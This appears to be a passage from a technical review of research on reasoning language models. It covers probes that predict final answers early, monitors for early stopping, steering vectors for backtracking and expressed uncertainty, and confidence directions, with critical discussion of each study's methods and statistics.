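In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted which answer a model would eventually give, right or wrong. They studied the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they compared a probe's prediction, the model's answer when forced to give one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgment. Gemini read only the text so far and could decline to name an answer.

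On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text reader lagged far behind. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together, although the gap between them was larger for GPT-OSS than for R1. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative because the model writes as if it were working out an answer it already has. In one trace about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, yet R1 went through all four options three times.

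A linear probe on one token's activation averaged only 31.9% accuracy on R1's MMLU traces, barely above chance, while a probe that took a learned weighted average over all tokens so far reached 88.0%. The answer is therefore not readily available at every token, and the second probe may combine information that the model hasn't yet combined.

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored near chance. Any probe trained on random labels would do so on new questions, so this control doesn't rule out that the original probe computes part of the answer itself. Forced answering is better evidence because the model has to produce the answer. Also, when the two methods disagreed early in R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer was more often correct.

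Even so, an early answer may be a first guess that the model goes on to check. Most of the text skipped by stopping R1 early made no difference to the score, but some of it did. Stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

The probe also provides evidence on whether written second thoughts reflect real uncertainty. Its confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1. Backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations appeared at 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% of steps in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these behaviors are genuine when they appear. But the confident traces still contain them at almost half the rate of the others, and those traces probably come from easier questions,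 which would prompt fewer second thoughts anyway.

Timing within a trace would be stronger evidence, but the results were mixed. On MMLU, R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window length. It is therefore unclear whether steering the model away from written reconsideration would prevent it from changing its answer or only stop it from writing about the change.

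### Streaming monitors and simpler cues

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, made the most thorough comparison between a probe and simple cues. They marked the end of the first correct solution in each trace and treated everything after as overthinking. From 61 MATH-500 traces, they took the 20 tokens before this boundary and the 20 after. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B told the two groups apart with 85.9% accuracy. A classifier given only token position did no better than chance, and one given single words and word pairs reached 63.4%.

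A probe could pass this test by detecting the end of any solution, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another probe to separate the ends of correct solutions from the ends of incorrect ones, which use similar closing phrases. Its AUC was 0.87 over 725 solution endings, compared with 0.54 using the words alone. Within the 11 traces in which the model failed and then succeeded, AUC was 0.85. Question difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is within one trace. The sample is small, but the result is the best evidence here that activations track correctness itself.

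The ROM monitor reads hidden states as the model generates and keeps a running memory. When its score passes 0.5, the system goes back to the nearest sentence end or line break and adds a phrase that prompts a final answer.

The monitor could learn to detect second attempts instead of overthinking, because the first attempt was correct in 273 of the 284 training traces and a second attempt therefore nearly always counted as overthinking. After adjustment for token position, the monitor's scores identified later attempts with an AUC of 0.78. Wang and colleagues added training traces with a wrong attempt followed by a right one, which reduced the AUC to 0.53. Of 15 natural traces in which the model corrected itself, the monitor had stopped ten before the correction, but it stopped only two after the new traces were added.

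In tests on five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened responses by 28% to 77% and matched or exceeded the original accuracy in 22 of 25 cases. The stopping point mattered. On two models, cutting traces at a fixed or random point while keeping the same share of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points. Adding the final-answer prompt to full traces changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.4 points, so the prompt alone explains little of these results.

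The accuracy gains on hard problems still call for caution, because every run was limited to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-14B, one of the five models, averaged 16,613 tokens on AIME 2025 when Tu and colleagues ran it without intervention. The limit must therefore have cut off many of the original traces, so scoring higher than the original models doesn't show that ROM matches a model allowed to finish its reasoning.

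Wang and colleagues also compared their monitor with other stopping rules. Dynasor, for example, repeatedly checks the model's current answer and stops when it is stable. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, use no probe either, and stop when the end-of-thinking token ranks high enough among the possible next tokens. These are averages over the five benchmarks for the distilled Qwen 32B:

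| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 2,966 |
| Rank of the end-of-thinking token (Wei and colleagues) | 64.9% | 2,981 |
| Correctness probe (Zhang and colleagues) | 65.8% | 2,617 |
| Stable answer (Dynasor) | 67.4% | 2,556 |
| ROM (Wang and colleagues) | 67.8% | 1,663 |

The correctness probe did no better than waiting for the answer to stabilize. ROM's accuracy was also about the same as Dynasor's, given margins of several points on most individual benchmarks, but ROM used about a third fewer tokens. Hidden states therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model stop earlier. But part of ROM's advantage comes from its own computation. When Wang and colleagues replaced ROM's memory with a linear classifier, token-level training accuracy fell from 96.1% to 62.5%.

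Probes transfer unevenly between tasks. For the distilled Llama, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.83 on GSM8K, as good as a probe trained on GSM8K. On KnowLogic its AUC was 0.63, but even a probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67. Calibration transferred less well. On AIME, the MATH probe's calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. A fixed stopping threshold depends on calibration, so on a new task it could stop the model too early or too late even when the probe still ranks answers well.

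Probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU predicted final answers on GPQA-Diamond with 67.8% accuracy for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, compared with about 25% by chance. The monitors ROM and DyCon did better in practice. ROM was trained with labels only from MATH-500 but shortened responses on all four other benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. DyCon, fitted on MATH, saved 19% to 33% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Both systems still need to be fitted separately for each model.

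## Steering experiments on backtracking, uncertainty and example-testing

To find out whether a model uses the information that probes detect, researchers have to change its activations and see how its output changes. Venhoff and colleagues tested individual reasoning behaviors this way in three distilled models (Llama 8B, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B). They computed a vector for each behavior, added or subtracted it during generation, and counted how often the behavior appeared.

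To choose the behaviors, they read 100 traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o and settled on six labels. GPT-4o then labeled responses to 100 tasks from five distilled models and five ordinary ones. Venhoff and colleagues give these average shares of sentences:

| Label | Distilled models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 9% | 2% |
| Example-testing | 6% | 5% |
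| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Restating the task | 7% | 9% |
| Deduction | 52% | 57% |

The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. Multiplying backtracking's share of sentences by these lengths gives roughly one backtracking sentence per response for the distilled models, compared with one in every seven responses for the ordinary models. Example-testing is much less distinctive, since its share is nearly the same in both groups. It appears about twice as often per response in the distilled models mainly because their responses are twice as long. Venhoff and colleagues left restating and deduction out of the steering experiments because every language model does both, and computed vectors for the other four behaviors.

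### From labeled sentences to vectors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, lateral thinking and creative problem solving. The distilled models answered them, and GPT-4o divided their reasoning traces into labeled passages, using a one-line definition of each label. The definition of backtracking was "The model decides to change its approach."

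Such short definitions leave many decisions to the labeler. In a trace about a riddle whose answer is a map, R1 proposes a city without residential buildings and adds that this doesn't quite fit. GPT-4o labeled that sentence as example-testing. It labeled the next sentence, which starts with "Wait, perhaps", as backtracking, although R1 had already rejected the idea in the first sentence. In another trace, it labeled "Hmm, let's see" as expressed uncertainty.

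For each labeled passage, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over up to ten tokens of the passage and the token just before it. They included the earlier token because a model predicts each token from the activation at the previous position, so the activation used to predict "Wait" comes just before the word itself. At each layer, they averaged these activations over all traces containing the behavior, subtracted the overall mean, and rescaled the result. This gave a candidate vector u for each behavior at every layer, and they then had to pick one layer per behavior.

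### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

The exact way to measure a layer's influence is activation patching. Researchers replace an activation a with another value a′, run the rest of the model, and record the change in some measure L of the output:

ΔL = L(a′) − L(a)

Each replacement takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of a:

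ΔL ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂L/∂a

One backward pass gives the gradients at all layers. Venhoff and colleagues set a′ = a + u at the position before each labeled passage, so the estimated change in L is uᵀ ∂L/∂a. For example, if u is (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.1), the estimate is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. They averaged the estimates' absolute values over all passages with the same label.

The formula assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose that adding a fraction s of the vector changes L by s − 0.4s². The initial rate predicts a change of 1 for the whole vector, but the true change is 0.6. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports errors of this kind. Its estimates correlated only weakly with exact results (R² = 0.27) and were too large by a factor of about two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the largest part of the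 error grows with the square of the change to the activation. Doubling a vector therefore doubles the estimate but quadruples that part of the error. This matters here because the rescaled vectors are as long as an average activation. Exact patching takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of components to test, but these models have only 28 to 48 layers, so checking the estimates on a sample of passages would have taken little.

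The choice of L is also puzzling. Venhoff and colleagues give L as the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. When measured from the model's own unchanged prediction, it starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero, so the formula would give zero for every layer. Their plotted scores are well above zero, so they must have computed something slightly different.

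The scores peaked in the middle layers. Llama's were also high in its first layers, but the vectors there resembled the model's representations of particular tokens. Venhoff and colleagues excluded those layers because a vector there might promote certain words instead of a behavior. They chose these layers:

| Behavior | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 12 | 17 | 29 |
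| Expressed uncertainty | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Example-testing | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 12 | 18 | 24 |

A high score at layer 12 means that the vector changes the next-token prediction a lot, in whatever way. It doesn't show that this layer determines whether Llama backtracks. Four different behaviors score high at layer 12, as we would expect if the layer were sensitive to any large vector. Scores for random vectors of the same length would have helped to test this explanation.

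### What changed in the traces

Venhoff and colleagues added or subtracted each vector at its chosen layer while the models worked on 50 new tasks. In all three models, adding a vector increased the share of sentences with its label and subtracting it reduced that share. They show effect sizes only as bars, without printed values, on a scale that runs to 70% of sentences. When a behavior is rare, subtraction can change its share much less than addition can. If backtracking makes up 4% of sentences, subtraction can lower that share by at most four percentage points, while addition could raise it by dozens.

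One published example shows why these shares are hard to interpret. The task was to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, and the vector was for adding knowledge. These are counts of labeled passages in Qwen 14B's responses:

| | All passages | Adding knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| No steering | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Vector subtracted | 8 | 2 | 25% |

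Subtraction left the share unchanged and shortened the whole response. The model also wrote that the deck has 27 cards that aren't hearts, when it has 39, an error that would change the probability from the correct 13.8% to 9.5%. One response can't establish that steering caused the error, but the experiment did not score accuracy, so steering could make many more answers wrong without affecting the results.

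Another weakness is that GPT-4o both picked the passages that define each vector and judged whether steering had worked. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes mislabeled passages. Random errors would mostly blur the results, but consistent ones could inflate them. For example, if GPT-4o tends to call any sentence starting with "Wait" backtracking, the vector will partly represent writing "Wait", and GPT-4o will count the added instances as backtracking. Human labels on the steered traces, or a count of how often the model actually switched to a different method, would be a more independent test.

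The 1,000-token cap limits the results to the opening of a long trace, before most of the late re-checking that other researchers want to remove. The results also can't show whether a model steered to backtrack eventually settles on an answer or keeps changing it.

Despite these limits, steering had consistent effects in both directions across three models, which is good evidence that the vectors influence the labeled behaviors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) builds on the same labeling method and uses backtracking vectors taken from a base model.

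### Overlap between the vectors

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the behaviors have distinct mechanisms, and they describe the vectors as largely orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The cosine similarities only partly support this:

| Pair of vectors | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking and uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Backtracking and deduction | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty and deduction | 0.49 | 0.64 |
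| Backtracking and adding knowledge | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Uncertainty and adding knowledge | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Random directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions have cosine similarities very close to zero, so 0.78 is a large overlap between Qwen 14B's backtracking and uncertainty vectors. Because the rescaled vectors at a given layer all have the same length, adding the backtracking vector moves the activation 78% as far along the uncertainty direction as adding the uncertainty vector would.

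Some of this overlap makes sense, because models often express doubt just before they change approach. The overlap between backtracking and deduction is harder to explain this way and may come from how the researchers built the vectors. If the overall mean covered exactly the labeled passages, the vectors before rescaling, weighted by how common each label is, would sum to zero, so at least one pair would have negative similarity. But every similarity in the published comparison is positive. The comparison omits example-testing, but at 6% of sentences that label is probably too rare to balance the others.

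The vectors therefore seem to share a component that isn't specific to any behavior, possibly because of the token positions used to compute them. Each behavior's average covers only a passage of up to ten tokens and the token before it, while the overall mean covers all tokens, so every vector may contain something typical of the start of a sentence.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that steering shows that the mechanisms differ despite the overlap. However, their chart shows only each vector's effect on the behavior it targets. To separate backtracking from uncertainty, they would need to show that the backtracking vector increases changes of approach without also increasing expressions of doubt.

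### Attention heads linked to second thoughts

All of a model's components write to the residual stream, so a vector found there doesn't show which component produces a behavior. CREST, the method in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), instead finds individual attention heads whose activity correlates with the model reconsidering earlier steps, and edits only those heads.

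They split traces at blank lines and called a step "non-linear" if it contained any of ten phrases, such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify", and "linear" otherwise. This puts backtracking and verification in one category. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that behaviors found by keyword often fail to reappear when the model regenerates the passage.

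Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe for every head to predict a step's label from the head's output at the blank line that ends the step. They used equal numbers of linear and non-linear steps, so guessing would score 50%. In the distilled Qwen 1.5B, probes on some heads scored above 85%. Most of these heads were in the deeper layers, with some in the middle. Probes on randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance.

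But a probe reads the activation after the model has written the step. A head that only detects the word "Wait" in the earlier text would score well even if it had no role in producing it. The random-token control doesn't rule this out.

Intervention provides better evidence. After each step, Zhang and colleagues took the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes and subtracted a multiple of each head's vector from its output. On one problem, the unsteered model took 17 steps. Suppressing non-linear reasoning cut the total to 12, and amplifying it raised the total to 45. All three traces reached the right answer. Over 100 MATH-500 problems, the number of non-linear steps changed with the strength of the steering. The same edit to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes left the number of steps largely unchanged.

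Venhoff and colleagues lacked this control, but the two sets of heads may differ in ways other than accuracy. The accurate heads are mostly in deeper layers, and their outputs may also be larger, in which case subtracting their averages makes a bigger change. A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with edits of the same size.

### How CREST edits a head

Each head's vector in CREST is its average output over non-linear steps, without the average for linear steps subtracted as it would be in a difference of means. Suppose a head's average output is (5, 2) at non-linear steps and (5, 0) at linear ones. A difference of means would give (0, 2), which contains only what separates the two kinds of step, whereas CREST's vector would be (5, 2), which consists mostly of what they share. To reduce noise in their vectors, Zhang and colleagues combine the outputs of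 all heads in a layer, find the directions along which these vary most, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in those directions. This filter doesn't use information about which steps were linear, so it can't specifically remove what the two kinds of step have in common.

During generation, CREST edits the selected heads only at the last token of each step. It removes the component along v, a vector of length 1, and then restores the output's original length:

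x′ = ‖x‖ · (x − (vᵀx)v) / ‖x − (vᵀx)v‖

For x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), removing the component of x along v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Rescaling this to the original length of about 2.24 gives (1.79, −1.34). The method was designed this way mainly to avoid having a steering coefficient to tune. The disadvantage is that rescaling magnifies everything that remains, most of all when x was almost parallel to v.

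Zhang and colleagues chose how many heads to edit by trying several values on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Editing 38% of all heads gave the best results, so they used that percentage for every model and task. For the distilled Qwen 1.5B, which has 336 heads, that is about 128 heads, compared with about 24 in the earlier test, and such a large number is hard to reconcile with a small set of specialized heads.

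### Accuracy and token use with CREST

CREST's benchmark tests used sampling at temperature 0.6 and a cap of 32,768 tokens, so truncation is much less of a concern than in the experiments with 1,000 tokens. These are the results for two distilled Qwen models, before and after steering:

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.0% → 84.8% | 5,497 → 4,106 | 91.6% → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 |
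| AIME 2022–24 | 17.8% → 20.0% | 17,034 → 13,388 | 44.4% → 44.4% | 13,709 → 9,488 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 30.0% | 15,974 → 11,101 | 43.3% → 43.3% | 12,139 → 8,083 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.5% → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 | 87.5% → 92.5% | 5,912 → 3,937 |

The token savings were consistent, between 21% and 38%. On the AIME problems, three larger models used 8% to 23% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, so the effect is not limited to models distilled from R1.

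The accuracy gains are much less certain. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, and Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report a gain of only 3.3 points for the same model on the same test. The largest gain, on AMC 2023, is seven problems out of 40. For the distilled Qwen 32B, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3% to 40.9%, but Sheng and colleagues measured 55.8% for that model without steering. Such a low baseline suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the grader extracted answers, which CREST may have partly fixed.

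Two of the benchmarks were also used to build CREST. Zhang and colleagues chose the share of heads on AIME 2022–24, and they describe their calibration data as 500 examples from MATH-500, which has only 500 problems. CREST also did not always perform best. On MATH-500 with the 1.5B model, the stopping rule Dynasor reached 89.0% accuracy with 3,267 tokens, which was more accurate than CREST and used fewer tokens.

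Venhoff and colleagues measured behaviors but not accuracy. These tests measured accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the steered models backtracked or verified in the benchmark runs, so the savings could come from less backtracking and verification, shorter steps or earlier endings.

### Single heads compared with whole layers

Adding a vector to the residual stream tests whether later layers respond to it, regardless of its source, while editing an attention head tests whether that head's own output matters. Head-level steering could therefore support a more specific claim about mechanism, if the heads are well chosen.

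Probe accuracy is a doubtful basis for that choice. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers heads along a direction for correct reasoning, reports that many heads can carry readable information about a property, but only a few change the model's answer when edited. It selects heads by the effect of editing them. *ChainSearch* (2026) studied correctness directions on a synthetic search task and found no consistent improvement from steering either the heads that best separated right from wrong reasoning or random heads. In one setup, probe-based steering of all 22 available heads corrected three of 256 outcomes and spoiled seven. Correctness is probably harder to steer than backtracking, since a vector can make a model write "Wait" without improving its reasoning.

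Zhang and colleagues also argue that steering heads works better than steering with one global vector. They compared CREST with SEAL, which shifts the hidden state as a whole. On MATH-500 with the 7B model, CREST scored 92.4% with 2,661 tokens and SEAL 91.2% with 3,335. But the two methods also compute and apply their vectors differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing heads. In an earlier experiment, summarized in *DISCO* (2025), Im and Li found that steering the residual stream generally worked better than steering attention or MLP outputs, but they did not examine reasoning behaviors. To settle the question for backtracking, researchers would have to steer heads and the residual stream using the same labeled passages and the same kind of edit, matched by how much each edit changes the residual stream.

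## Steering a model's confidence and its expressed doubt

Models often express doubt just before they change approach, so raising a model's confidence might make it backtrack less. "Confidence" can mean a rating the model gives when asked (stated confidence) or a signal in its activations that affects what it does next (internal confidence). A model can be confident in either sense and still be wrong. For example, it can rate a wrong answer 9 out of 9 and stop reasoning.

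*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies how confidence affects a model's decision to stop. It uses three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3 and Qwen3, both trained with RL, and a Qwen model distilled from R1.

### Many proposals of the same answer

An answer proposal is a sentence in a trace where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly finish within another sentence or two. For example, "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Let me make sure 12 is correct" doesn't, because the model is only questioning an answer, and neither does "Maybe the answer is 12", because the model is only guessing.

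Cheng and colleagues used a language model to find the proposals in about 9,400 traces from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with one unique answer | 84.4% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Average proposals in those traces | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Average proposals in all traces | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Most proposals therefore repeat an answer the model has already given. This happens on easy questions as well as hard ones. In traces with only one unique answer, Olmo 3 made an average of 8.6 proposals on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 9.7 on the competition problems of AIME 2026.

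The counting rules probably make the models look more settled than they are, because an answer that a model suggests with "maybe" and then drops isn't counted. The sample also excludes traces that ran out of tokens before reaching a final answer. A model may also propose the same wrong answer nine times, so a settled model isn't necessarily accurate.

### A confidence direction from self-ratings

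To measure stated confidence, Cheng and colleagues stopped the trace after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9 give a rating of 7.7.

The confidence direction is the difference in mean activations between 100 proposals rated above the median and 100 rated below it, measured at the last token of the added words. Directions from the five benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Asking for a rating from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", gave directions that steered about as well.

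The ratings themselves are a poor guide to whether a model is about to stop. Their correlation with whether a proposal was the last one in its trace was only 0.15, and in traces with wrong answers it was 0.01. The activations at the proposals were more informative, as these correlations for a smaller test set show:

| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, all traces | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Projection on the confidence direction, all traces | 0.49 | 0.64 |
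| Stated rating, wrong answers only | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Projection on the confidence direction, wrong answers only | 0.36 | 0.58 |

When these models settle on a wrong answer, their activations still move along the confidence direction, but their stated confidence ratings hardly change. This is good evidence that internal and stated confidence can diverge, and that neither measures correctness.

In the distilled model, the projection did not correlate with stopping. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether RL strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. Comparing the three models can't answer that question, because they differ in much more than whether they went through RL.

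### Transfer in one direction only

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a commitment direction by subtracting the mean activation at earlier proposals from the mean at final ones. They then steered with each direction and measured the stated rating and the backtracking probability, which is the chance that the token after a proposal is one of seven words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". In unsteered traces, one of these words followed 52% to 62% of earlier proposals and fewer than 2% of final ones.

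The table gives the difference between steering down and steering up for each model's best direction. For example, subtracting Olmo 3's confidence direction raised its backtracking probability by 0.361 and adding it lowered the probability by 0.224, so the difference is 0.585.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability | Stated rating (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
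| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| Distilled Qwen | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| Distilled Qwen | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as a direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction barely changed the ratings. The steering vectors were about as long as a typical activation, which is a large edit, but adding and subtracting the vectors had opposite effects, so they did more than disrupt the model.

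The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers where the confidence direction worked best. By contrast, the uncertainty vector that Venhoff and colleagues built from sentences expressing doubt overlapped heavily with their backtracking vector.

A likely explanation is that the commitment direction acts on the wording of the next step. When Cheng and colleagues converted Olmo 3's directions into scores for vocabulary words, the commitment direction corresponded to "However", "But" and the start of the tag that ends the reasoning. The confidence direction corresponded to "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "controversial" at the other. A general signal of certainty could plausibly influence both a rating and the choice to continue, but there is no reason to expect a push toward "But" to change a rating.

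The test favored each direction on its own task, because the confidence direction came from the token just before the model states its rating and the commitment direction came from the ends of proposals. This may partly explain why the commitment direction had a weak effect on ratings, but it makes the confidence direction's effect on backtracking more impressive.

Two further controls test simpler explanations. The added words might just make the model report how likely it was to write "Wait". To test this, Cheng and colleagues built a third direction from proposals with high and low backtracking probability. It changed backtracking even more, by 0.79 to 0.95, but changed the ratings by only 0.4 to 1.1. The confidence direction might also reflect position, because models give higher ratings later in a trace. Choosing high- and low-rated proposals from similar positions removed 83% of the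 difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

### Steering compared with confident and hedged sentences

If confidence makes a model stop, perhaps writing a confident sentence into its trace would work as well as changing its activations. Cheng and colleagues took proposals after which the model had backtracked and either replaced the proposal with a confident version, added a confident sentence after it, or steered its last token. They also added a neutral sentence that gave the answer without confident wording. The table shows the change in how often the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens:

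| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident proposal | +3.0% | +6.6% | +15.2% |
| Add a neutral sentence | +6.2% | +18.2% | +23.8% |
| Add a confident sentence | +15.9% | +27.3% | +44.2% |
| Steer the last token (α = 1) | +10.5% | +15.6% | +26.2% |

Adding a confident sentence worked best, but for Qwen3 the neutral sentence was two-thirds as effective. Restating the answer makes the model more likely to stop, whatever the wording. Confident wording adds the other 9 to 20 percentage points, and steering had a somewhat larger effect than the confident wording alone.

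Steering lowered the probability of backtracking by 48% to 71%, while adding a confident sentence lowered it by only 3% to 31%, yet steering ended fewer traces than the sentence did. A model can keep reasoning without first writing "Wait", so the next word is an imperfect measure of whether the model has settled on an answer.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the opposite effect by introducing doubt at final proposed answers. For Qwen3, steering away from confidence reduced the share of traces ending within 256 tokens by 27.8%. Replacing the proposal with a hedged version reduced it by 15.8%, and adding a hedge reduced it by 4.6%. The added hedge may have had little effect because it also repeated the answer.

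### Steering whole traces

Cheng and colleagues then moved from steering one token to steering every token after a proposal, with smaller coefficients. Adding the confidence direction after a mid-trace proposal shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511. Depending on the model, adding the direction reduced the number of further proposals by 2.0 to 6.2, and subtracting it increased the number by 3.3 to 6.0. Accuracy changed little, but they chose the coefficients partly to keep it stable.

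In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will fall. So they also steered from the first token with α = 0.1, a tenth of the length of a typical activation. In another set of runs they waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens. The length changes below are averages over the five benchmarks:

| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 accuracy, unsteered | 80.8% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
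| AIME 2026 accuracy, steered from the start | 75.8% | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| AIME 2026 accuracy, steered after 5,000 tokens | 79.2% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Change in length, steered from the start | −15.2% | −8.4% | −20.0% |
| Change in length, steered after 5,000 tokens | −7.1% | −3.0% | −10.4% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped. Olmo 3's results fit this explanation, since delaying the steering recovered most of its lost accuracy, but the distilled model's accuracy fell further with the delay, which the explanation does not predict. All these differences are small. Olmo 3's five-point drop amounts to six of 120 traces (four for each of 30 problems).

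Steering from the start lowered average accuracy across all five benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while delayed steering changed it by −0.7 to +0.4 points. Some of that recovery came from responses that were never steered. The distilled model's MMLU-Pro responses averaged 3,717 tokens, so many must have ended before steering began.

On one AIME problem, the correct answer is 107. Without steering, Olmo 3 proposed 107 and then wrote that the true answer might be smaller. With steering, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. The vector contains no information about whether 107 is right, so it could just as easily make the model accept a wrong answer.

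Models also stop reasoning without being confident. Some unsteered traces ended with the model remarking on how long it had spent and settling for its current answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high confidence may be enough to make a model stop but isn't necessary. They caution that steering may make a model rely on this direction more than it normally does.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

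A single confidence direction does not distinguish between sources of doubt, such as a vague question or conflicting evidence. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

They didn't need labeled traces. They started with words for doubt and certainty, and took the vector that the model uses to score each word at its output. They then multiplied these vectors by an averaged Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, to get a direction for each word at the middle layer. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. They then adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to one another.

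Because of that last step, the right angles don't show that models distinguish the four kinds of uncertainty. An earlier check by Braun and colleagues is more informative. They compared activations on pairs of prompts that evoked one kind of uncertainty without naming it. The difference in activations for ambiguity corresponded to the word "ambiguous", for conflicting evidence to "controversial", and for missing information to "unable".

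To predict errors, they measured how strongly the activation at the end of the reasoning aligned with the four directions, and multiplied this by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. They tested this score on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, again using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The score reached 0.71, compared with 0.69 for trace length alone. When they compared only traces of similar length, the AUC for length fell to 0.52, as expected, while the AUC for their score was still about 0.69.

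Much of that comes from entropy, which alone reached 0.63 to 0.69, depending on the model, under the same length control. Combining entropy with the directions added 2 to 6 points. The score may still partly measure difficulty, but it needs no labels and did better on new benchmarks than correctness probes trained on other data.

The evidence from steering is much weaker. Braun and colleagues added the directions to Qwen3.5's activations and give examples in which it hesitates over simple questions. In one, they steered 50 tokens of the reasoning toward ambiguity, and the model lost confidence in that passage. They don't count how often this happens. Since the directions come from words for doubt, steering may directly make those words more likely without making the model less sure of its answer.

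### Hedging words as a sign of error

The words for doubt in a trace can also help predict errors, without any access to activations. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and verification phrases, such as "let me check". They combined the counts in a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = hedges / (verifications + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two verifications scores 2, and a trace with no hedges scores 0. The idea is that doubt matters less when the model follows it with a check. The word lists differ by model, and Pandey and colleagues built each from 90 unlabeled traces.

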